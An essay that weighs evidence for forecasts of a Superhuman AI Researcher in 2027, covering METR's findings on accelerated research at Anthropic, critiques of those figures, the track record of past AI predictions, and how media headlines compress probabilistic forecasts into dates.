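The main published evidence for the 2027 forecasts comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast successive models' scores rose before and after October 2025, dating unreleased models by when most employees could first use them. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so a year of progress at the later rate equals about two years at the earlier one. Three unreleased models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using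 AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's is higher because it includes newer unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR also varied its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed among the tasks, the estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. These assumptions matter because a ten-point gain on hard tasks represents as much improvement as a ten-point gain on easy ones only if the scale spaces the tasks correctly.

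When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations, according to Bot Mutiny, are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Naam says in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. A company can often catch up quickly by learning from what others have done, but it loses this advantage once it is in front. METR accepts that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later growth look more impressive than it was.

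However, the newest models make a lasting speedup look more likely than a one-time jump. Progress at Anthropic has very probably sped up, but the published evidence is not enough to choose between the figures of 1.4 and 1.9.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train its models. According to Rodriguez's account of METR's report in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025, but they don't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI now causes about 80% of the acceleration.

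Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that guess, and its staff had no consensus on the question. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff also said that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, and that there are some signs it will soon do more on its own.

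Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project infer that AI is currently multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Their reasoning is roughly that progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI causes 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7. (Applying the 80% as an exponent instead gives 1.67.) If METR's lower estimate of 1.4 is right, the same calculation gives only about 1.3. If 1.9 is right but AI causes half of the increase, it gives 1.45.

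The group stresses that a 1.7-fold speed-up of all progress is a much larger claim than a 1.7-fold gain in each employee's productivity. A researcher who finishes her code in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first but came to doubt the 80%. Tadepalli argues that METR ruled out training compute as the cause without ruling out experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas. He thinks Anthropic would have been crazy not to expand it, because researchers who work faster have more ideas to test. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which

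software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

In Greenblatt's model, if experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any help from AI. That would explain only about a quarter of an excess of 0.9. But Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand research compute in proportion to the help its researchers got from AI, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. This seems to follow from the exponents. If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour contributes 55% of the gain in software progress (measured in logarithms), and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

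Tadepalli infers the expansion from Anthropic's incentives rather than its records, so METR may have seen figures that counter his argument. But work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also supports it. Naam reports that they found faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they left open how much came from AI.

Whether this counts against METR is partly a matter of definition. If Anthropic bought more experimental compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI is still part of the cause. But a speed-up that needs more and more chips is harder to sustain than one that needs only better software, so anyone worried about an explosive feedback loop has good reason to care which kind Anthropic has.

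### Twelve times as productive?

Anthropic's staff report a much bigger effect on their own work. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, they said on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

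Tadepalli asks what else the staff would have to believe. He had earlier found that, in Greenblatt's model, AI could produce a speed-up of about 1.6 times by making each researcher seven times as fast. But if AI did that, he now says, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than lose its frontier AI models. Under the formula, losing the AI would cut software progress to about 34% of its current rate (7^-0.55), and so would cutting compute to 9% (0.09^0.45). Tadepalli suspects that few researchers at Anthropic would accept either trade.

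OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's compute or headcount they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 30% of the compute or 40% of the headcount. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply AI makes each researcher only about 1.3 times as fast, and overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. He expects the true effect to be a little larger.

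The two surveys had different baselines, however. Anthropic's staff compared their best model with having no AI, while OpenAI's researchers compared frontier AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that could already do a lot. OpenAI's figure of 1.3 therefore leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 was contributing. OpenAI's question is still better, because people have to weigh AI against things whose value they know from experience, and it is harder to answer with a round number chosen out of enthusiasm.

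In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud compared two AI models without relying on self-reports. They randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script, a program that adapts a trained model, run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot covering one task with a single number to improve, the kind of work where AI does best. But it is far better evidence than an emoji poll, and it suggests that a newer model can help much more than an older one on some research tasks.

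Tadepalli also sees evidence against the 80% in Google DeepMind's recovery. Six months earlier its public models had looked hopelessly behind, and he had dismissed the company because he thought stronger internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. Then its new Gemini models did very well on benchmarks. DeepMind's own figures on research automation are closer to OpenAI's than to METR's picture of Anthropic. He concedes that DeepMind is probably still behind on unreleased models. AI could also be giving Anthropic a great deal of help while DeepMind catches up by other means. But DeepMind's recovery does count against the idea that whichever company first has AI speeding up its research will pull away from the rest.

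### From 1.7 to a Superhuman AI Researcher

The AI Futures Project's own model had not predicted a speed-up this large. Less than three months earlier, it had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026, even with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive in the group. The group calculates that the world is now five months ahead of its *AI 2027* scenario on this measure. It then used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive, including a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson.

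| Method | What it carries forward | Date of a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported uplift | Reported gains in productivity, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The rising effect of each ECI point on software research | July or December 2027 |
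| Davidson's toy model | Superintelligence in about a year, if a software-only singularity occurs | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures model | Simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |

The straight-line method is the group's best reply to doubts about the 80%, because it assumes that automation causes no further acceleration. If Anthropic keeps up its recent pace, for whatever reason, the line still reaches a SAR by the end of 2027. That pace may not last if it depends on unusually fast growth in experimental compute. The method also needs a starting level for AI's research taste, which is a setting in the model rather than something METR measured. In the median run of the filtered model, AI already matched the median human researcher's taste in September 2026. A lower starting level would make the SAR date later.

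The automation-level method uses a graph Anthropic published. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extends the same kind of data and projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But companies may hand over the easiest work first, so the quick rise to 26% may be a poor guide to how long it will take to automate the last quarter of the work, which a SAR would also have to do.

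The filtered model gives the earliest date. It starts from the AI Futures model, which simulates many possible futures, each with different guesses about unknowns such as how quickly AI's research taste improves. The group kept only the runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 and looked at when a SAR arrived in them. This is a sensible way to learn from a surprise if the model is basically sound.

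But a model that gave the observation less than a 4% chance may be wrong. The surviving runs would then be the ones that happened to get November right, perhaps for reasons unrelated to what took place at Anthropic. The forecast dates also move later when the group adds a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, because the two readings together imply slower growth than the surviving runs usually have. Lifland and colleagues looked for what their model had got wrong and could not reach strong conclusions, but they think it very unlikely that modelling errors undermine their main conclusions.

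Most of the six dates start from Anthropic's index, its automation ratings, its employees' reports or METR's reading of all three, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence. If Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, for instance, several dates would move later together. The group's overall judgement is that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody slows down much. This is reasonable if the recent pace continues and benchmark gains carry over into research skill.

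### Will the acceleration feed on itself?

Progress can outpace the straight line only if each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. Suppose AI does all the research labour, the number of chips stays fixed, and AI software becomes twice as efficient. The same chips can then run twice as much AI labour. Under Tadepalli's formula, doubling labour while compute for experiments stays the same multiplies the pace of research by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If the next doubling of efficiency takes 1.3 times as much research as the last one, it therefore arrives sooner and progress speeds up, but if it takes twice as much, it arrives later and progress slows down.

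Real models would also become more capable, not just cheaper to run, which would strengthen the loop. Shortages of data or of computing power for experiments would weaken it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note METR published in July, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper that models whether these feedback effects could be strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining. METR's assessment of Anthropic does not settle that question, because a doubled pace of research is compatible with either a strengthening or a fading loop.

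METR looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration, but said it was not confident because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more information arrived. Anthropic redacted the analysis. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but she states that this depends on the acceleration compounding. Ege Erdil and Kokotajlo's disagreement about a software-only singularity is largely about whether it would compound.

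### Sixteen-minute tasks

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that AECI measures tasks with clear answers, and that it is unclear how well METR's findings apply to more complex work. Naam tries to fill that gap with what AI companies have published about their own use of AI.

In September, OpenAI released monthly data on how often its models succeeded at real research tasks of various lengths, and in November it published a longer, more detailed version. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period. Naam finds that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is more generous than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous or impossible instructions and for faults in the AI's tools. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR-style time horizons are 33 times higher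 than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than the Google one.

Some of that gap arises because METR's task lengths reflect the time generally skilled people take, and an expert in the particular field may be as much as ten times faster. If the full tenfold correction applied, the gap with OpenAI would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold. Exponential growth would also close the gap quickly. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if real horizons doubled every four months, they would reach today's benchmark estimates in under two years.

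Naam replies that real horizons are growing much more slowly than that, since OpenAI's fell further behind the forecasts between June and October. This is his strongest point because it concerns speed, and correcting for expert time would not remove it. But the data cover only four months, and researchers may also give AI messier jobs as it improves, which would hold down its success rate on tasks of any given length.

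Anthropic has released nothing as detailed, so outsiders cannot check whether its models would do better on the same measure. Naam calls this lack of disclosure irresponsible. Naam and METR could both be right if researchers get much more done by directing AI through many short tasks, which is close to how Anthropic's staff described their work. Anthropic could then be moving twice as fast and still be a long way from a SAR.

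### From AI research to everything else

The group gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, which would require progress beyond a SAR. TED-AI beats top experts at virtually all mental tasks, including AI research, so it also counts as a SAR. A forecaster who gives a SAR a 70% chance of arriving before 2028 and TED-AI a 35% chance must therefore think that, if a SAR arrives by then, TED-AI has a 50% chance of doing so too. If she gives TED-AI 65%, that chance rises to 93%.

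METR did not study the step from a SAR to TED-AI. The AI Futures model treats it as another milestone of AI research, so anything that speeds up AI research brings TED-AI closer. Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines reject that assumption. He finds it plausible that vaguely defined tasks will hold AI back, but says he has not thought about it nearly enough to join that debate.

The usual answer is that a company with superhuman researchers could have them work on whatever AI still does badly. This is persuasive where AI can practise against an automatic grader or where people have already written down most of what an expert knows, but less so for work like running a hospital or planning a drug trial, where it can take years to learn whether a decision was good. Superhuman researchers might find ways for AI to learn such work from far fewer examples, as human experts do. Nobody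 has shown that they would manage this within the few months that TED-AI's arrival in 2027 would require.

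## How have earlier short timelines fared when their dates came?

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI for about seventy years, and many of those dates have passed. Famous predictions that machines would soon match all human abilities have failed. In the last few years, though, most people who predicted AI's scores on particular tests guessed too low. Both facts affect how much to trust a forecast for 2027.

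### Simon's ten years

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, said in a 1957 lecture that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out. He also thought a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem in that time. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

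Simon's chess forecast came true 40 years after the lecture instead of ten, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. His theorem forecast is harder to score. In 1976 a computer worked through the many cases in a proof of the four-colour theorem, but mathematicians had designed the proof. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture largely by itself, solving an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years. The theorem forecast was off by a factor of two or four, depending on how much of the work the computer has to do. His forecast about all human work had plainly failed by 1985.

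Simon knew the subject as well as anyone. He had helped write the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems from a standard work of mathematical logic, and he seems to have taken early success on well-specified problems as a sign that programs would soon solve the rest. Forecasters could be making the same mistake today, since most of the evidence for 2027 timelines also comes from well-specified tasks.

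In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. Over a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after they wrote. Experts' predictions were much like amateurs', and both resembled predictions that had already failed. A date twenty years away is soon enough to be exciting but too distant for anyone to check soon. This is a good reason to distrust the older predictions, but it applies less to a forecast for 2027, which can be checked while people still remember who made it.

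### Next year for sure

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor checks public forecasts about AI as their dates arrive. The table shows some of the claims she collected. The verdicts are hers, except for the one on Musk's second claim.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will "probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Mostly false, though AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge |
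| Elon Musk, 2025 | Superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", that year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Not here in early December 2026, so false unless it arrives within weeks |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be writing 90% of the code in three to six months | September 2025 | False in the sense that matters |
| Victor Taelin, programmer, 2024 | His company will have AI that proves theorems as well as he does | End of 2025 | False |
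| kimmonismus, commentator, 2025 | An improved version of the AI agent Manus will replace half of all white-collar jobs in six months | 2025 | False |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | No single system will do more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage | End of 2025 | Correct |

Between his two claims, Musk moved his deadline back by a year and made the milestone harder. Someone who says "next year" every year may eventually be right, but his listeners can't tell from the prediction which year that will be. Musk also said "for sure", which didn't allow for the possibility that he was wrong.

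Amodei's forecast is harder to score because he did not specify whose code he meant or how to measure the 90%. Taylor rejects counting lines of code. AI can type most of a program's lines while people decide what it should do, find the mistakes and throw away the bad attempts. The forecast could also be true inside Anthropic and false nearly everywhere else. It would have been easy to test if Amodei had named a company and defined the 90% as the share of its accepted code that AI wrote and people left unchanged.

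Amodei has also said that AI surpassing human intelligence "could come as early as 2026", as Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash*. Because he said only that it could happen, he won't be proved wrong if it doesn't. Anthropic's official forecast is testable. The company wrote that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. This AI would match or exceed Nobel laureates in most disciplines and reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make the forecast precise enough to test and puts its chance of coming true at around 6%. It also gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction. The deadline is only months away, and the result will be a much better test of Amodei's company than the argument about lines of code.

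### How fast is reality moving compared with *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story about one possible future, but it contains many numbers. These make it possible to measure how fast the world is moving through the story, which is more useful than checking whether a single date was right. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) calculates a pace for each number. If the story has revenue doubling in six months and it really takes a year, for example, the pace is 50%. Overall, the report found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the story.

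The individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, four months later than predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year. The score rose to 74.5%, which was less than a fifth of the predicted gain.

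METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's April 2025 forecasting model, which is the fairer comparison for judging the model itself. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph the group shared. That graph contained an error, but it is the fairer basis for judging what people were told to expect.

The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged within each category first. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%.

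The group published all its numbers in a spreadsheet and moved its own dates later during 2025, which partly offsets the usual tendency to grade one's own work generously. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check that autumn, gave a more favorable result than the group's own assessment and put reality only about a month behind the forecast. The group also judged most of its verbal descriptions of 2025 to be on pace, but this deserves less weight because some of them were hard to get wrong and one passage was already true when published.

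*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that by August 2026 the pace had risen to roughly 70–90% of the scenario's. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. At 65% of that pace, those events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 70–90%, the same calculation has them starting between March and October 2027 and ending between spring 2028 and spring 2029. The group expects computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, which would make all these dates later. For the 65% pace, adjusting for this moved the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

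In early 2026, the group graded AI's speedup of AI research as well behind the scenario, mostly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when it wrote the scenario. Nine months later, after reading METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. AI research may really have accelerated that abruptly, but the early 2026 grade rested on very few measurements and may have been too low.

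It matters a great deal which grade is right, because the second half of *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up its own development. The predictions for 2025 mostly extended existing trends. Getting them roughly right shows that the authors can extend a trend, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens once AI does the research.

### The people who expected too little

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on particular threats to humanity, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what AI later did on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given these results a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal level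 at the olympiad in July 2025, and the superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of that happening so early.

These people also overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Across all resolved questions, the typical individual did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

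Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same error in newer forecasts. In August 2025 he had joined a forecasting panel run by the same institute, which put identical questions to AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The questions covered tests including FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of problems from programming competitions.

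| Question | What most forecasters expected | What Todd expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Less than Todd | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Well below Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | Range included the outcome | 5.7% |
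| Annualised revenue of AI companies, end of 2026 | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for all frontier companies | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd underestimated progress on both tests and may have overestimated it only on revenue.

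He gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he guessed that later progress would fall halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread low scores. If a score is growing exponentially, the rise from 2% to 4% takes about as long as the rise from 10% to 20%, so a model that still fails nearly every problem may be only a few doublings from solving most of them.

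Todd has a stake in this verdict because he argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. But the institute set the questions before anyone knew the answers, and he reports his own misses along with everyone else's.

His judgement of company leaders is easier to dispute. He thinks they were only a little too optimistic, and that anyone who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done pretty well. This may be true of what they said about the next models, but it is generous to Musk, whose claim that AI would be smarter than any human at anything was nowhere near true a year later.

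AI researchers made the largest forecasting error. In December 2024, over a thousand people who had published at the field's top conferences answered a survey asking when AI would solve an unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of these. The median answer was about 2054. Todd himself put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

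OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. When Todd wrote in October, nobody had formally validated the solution, and he expected that validation could take several years. That evidence alone would not yet settle whether the researchers were right.

But a second claim is much better supported. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library certified the proof as correct the next day. Techno-Science's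 *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that a mathematician at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

The Clay institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also quotes the mathematician James Maynard, who found the result slightly unsatisfying and noted that no human yet fully understands it. Alpöge chose the general direction, so it could be said that a person and an AI solved the problem together, though by his own account Claude far outpaced him near the end. A date of 2054 would be hard to defend now, even if the AI had to work entirely alone.

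Enthusiasts also got this date wrong. In 2024 the commentator Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. His forecast was about a year too early, while the researchers' median was 28 years too late.

Sceptics have also made testable predictions. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, published in 2025, Lunt predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself, would not have produced important scientific breakthroughs except by accident, and would not have taken many jobs outside a few fields. Lunt also expected broad agreement that language models had reached a plateau. The Riemann proof already counts heavily against the prediction about breakthroughs, and METR's findings at Anthropic count against the one about self-improvement. The prediction about jobs looks safer.

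### Why two scorers reach opposite verdicts

Taylor judged 12 claims about 2025 and found that ten had failed, nine of them because AI did less than predicted. Todd looked at roughly the same period and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little of AI.

Selection explains part of this. Taylor collects claims that people chose to make in public, and she points out that those who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. Hardly anyone posts a prediction of modest progress, but a panel also includes forecasters who don't publicize their views. People's memories are selective too. They remember the date in the title of *AI 2027*, but few remember that FutureSearch, which helped write the project's timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did (FutureSearch, *AI 2027 Six Months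 Later*, 2025).

Taylor and Todd also score different kinds of claims. Most of Taylor's failed claims are about AI replacing people or surpassing them in general, while most of Todd's questions are about test scores. Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters expected. Claims that AI would soon replace whole occupations, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice about radiologists, have done badly. Even within software, *AI 2027* predicted results on METR's benchmark well but, by Naam's calculation, overestimated the length of the real research tasks AI can handle by a factor of more than 100.

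Revenue does not fit this division neatly, because it measures what customers will pay for, yet it grew faster than nearly everyone expected. But $100 billion a year is only about 0.1 per cent of the world's output. AI companies can far exceed their sales forecasts for several years before economists see much difference in national accounts.

A survey of 421 people at the start of 2025 shows that Todd's "almost everyone" is too strong. Most respondents had found the survey through an AI newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that their median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low on a cybersecurity test and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Despite their high expectations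 for AI, they underestimated the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, forecasting $16 billion when the total was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the true figure.

Vague predictions make it easier for both sides to claim they were right. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", a claim that would be hard to refute even if 2027 ended without AGI. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades his essay *Situational Awareness*, and marks his prediction that open-source AI would fade as wrong because free models were only three to six months behind the best. A reader replied that the miss was less clear because the very best models were still proprietary. The scorecard, whose evidence was gathered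 using Claude, also notes that concrete predictions are the easiest to grade. This biases any scorecard towards numbers and away from the strategic claims that may matter more.

The tables also contain fewer separate tests than they appear to. A new model that is better at mathematics is usually better at programming and at using a computer, so one year of unexpectedly fast progress makes several forecasts too low. Todd's misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are probably closer to one surprise than two. The failed predictions of "AGI next year" are not independent either, since most came from people who were excited about the same few models at the same time.

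### What the record says about 2027

Since 2022, the typical forecaster has expected AI's test scores to rise more slowly than they did, and extending the recent trend would have been more accurate. Sounding extreme is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a forecast of these scores. The record supports predictions that AI will solve a hard, automatically graded benchmark next year.

Claims that AI will do everything people can do by a given year have a much worse record, but their failures are weaker evidence than they look. If human-level AI ever arrives, every forecast with an earlier date will have failed first, and we can learn very little about AI in 2027 from Simon's mistake about 1985. The failures do show that insiders tend to mistake success on tidy problems for success in general, though they cannot show when this will stop being a mistake. Mowshowitz is therefore too dismissive when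 he says, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, that past predictive failures are not what is important.

Forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher fall between these two kinds. Much of the system's work would be coding and experiments with measurable results, where AI has beaten expectations. But it would also need research taste, which matters more in the kind of work where AI has progressed more slowly than forecast. An AI company would adopt such a system far more quickly than a hospital or a bank would, so the slow spread of AI through the economy is only a weak reason to expect delay.

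The AI Futures Project's straight-line method gave September 2027 as its later date, ten months after the group published it. If we apply Todd's rule for company leaders, which allows the wait to be up to three times as long as stated, the date could be as late as May 2029. The rule is rough, and Todd derived it from shorter forecasts by other people, but it suggests that a forecaster could make the usual mistake of an optimistic insider and still be describing something that arrives only two and a half years after the forecast was published.

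The record also doesn't show whose long-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on the short-term questions had no consistent view of the long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform workers by 2030 were no more accurate about that year's progress than people who expected it later, and if anything slightly less accurate. Lifland and colleagues had thought harder than most about AI speeding up its own development, but they were still surprised by the acceleration they now believe METR found. Given this record, someone could reasonably put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at 20% or 60%, but would need much better evidence to justify 2% or 95%.

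## How do these claims create a sense of urgency?

Most people learn about AI timelines from headlines, or from politicians who warn that time is running out. A forecast usually changes before it reaches them, and the changes affect how urgent it seems. For example, someone who gives a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and someone who gives it 60% could both accept the headline "AI may take over AI research next year".

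### How a probability turns into a date

The forecast that Lifland and colleagues published on 10 November 2026 is a useful example because it was carefully written and spread widely. They made it conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development by much, and warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors. But "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", the post's title, includes neither the condition nor a probability, so they had begun to simplify their forecast before any journalist read it.

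Two days later, 凤凰网 published a Chinese account, *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). According to its headline, a former OpenAI researcher had changed his story and a super AI researcher might arrive next year. The article itself was good. It kept the condition, gave results from three methods that differed by more than a year, and noted that METR had only guessed at AI's share of the acceleration at Anthropic. The forecast also reached Latvia through Forbes. Jauns.lv's *2027 год может стать поворотным моментом на рынке труда* treats it as news about jobs, and its title calls 2027 a possible turning point for the labour market.

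| Version | Odds | Milestone | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, text | "Likely" in 2027 | SAR | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, text | 35–65% before 2028 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, title | "Looks like" it will happen in 2027 | Intelligence explosion | Not stated |
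| 凤凰网, headline | "May" arrive next year | SAR | Only in the article |
| Tadepalli, summing up | "They predict" it in 2027 | Superintelligence | Not stated |
| Jauns.lv, opening | Up to 65% before 2028 | AI that can automate most office tasks | Not stated |

Jauns.lv gives the full range a little further down, but a reader who stops at the opening sees only the highest figure. The article also replaces the original milestone, automating all white-collar work, with an easier one, automating most office tasks. Someone who believed the original forecast should give the easier milestone a higher probability, so the Latvian version makes the odds sound too high for the original milestone and possibly too low for the easier one. It also reports that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as people expected, but METR had compared the pace with the models' own past.

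The headline about the labour market is more misleading than any of this. The forecast was about what an AI system could do, but a turning point for jobs would also require employers to use it. Jauns.lv itself cites Anthropic research that found AI could in theory help with 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematics jobs, but people were using it for 33%.

People who know the subject well also reduce forecasts to a single year. Karthik Tadepalli, even while arguing against this forecast, went from "35–65%" to "they predict superintelligence in 2027" in consecutive sentences. Patel wrote that Daniel Kokotajlo sees an over 50% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and a few lines later that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". Neither writer can have misunderstood the numbers, but a single year is easier to remember and to argue about.

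Another way to shorten a forecast is to write that something *may* happen. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) told readers of Defense One on 19 November that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The phrase gives a date but not its likelihood, so anyone who puts the probability above zero can agree with it, including people whose median forecast is in the 2040s.

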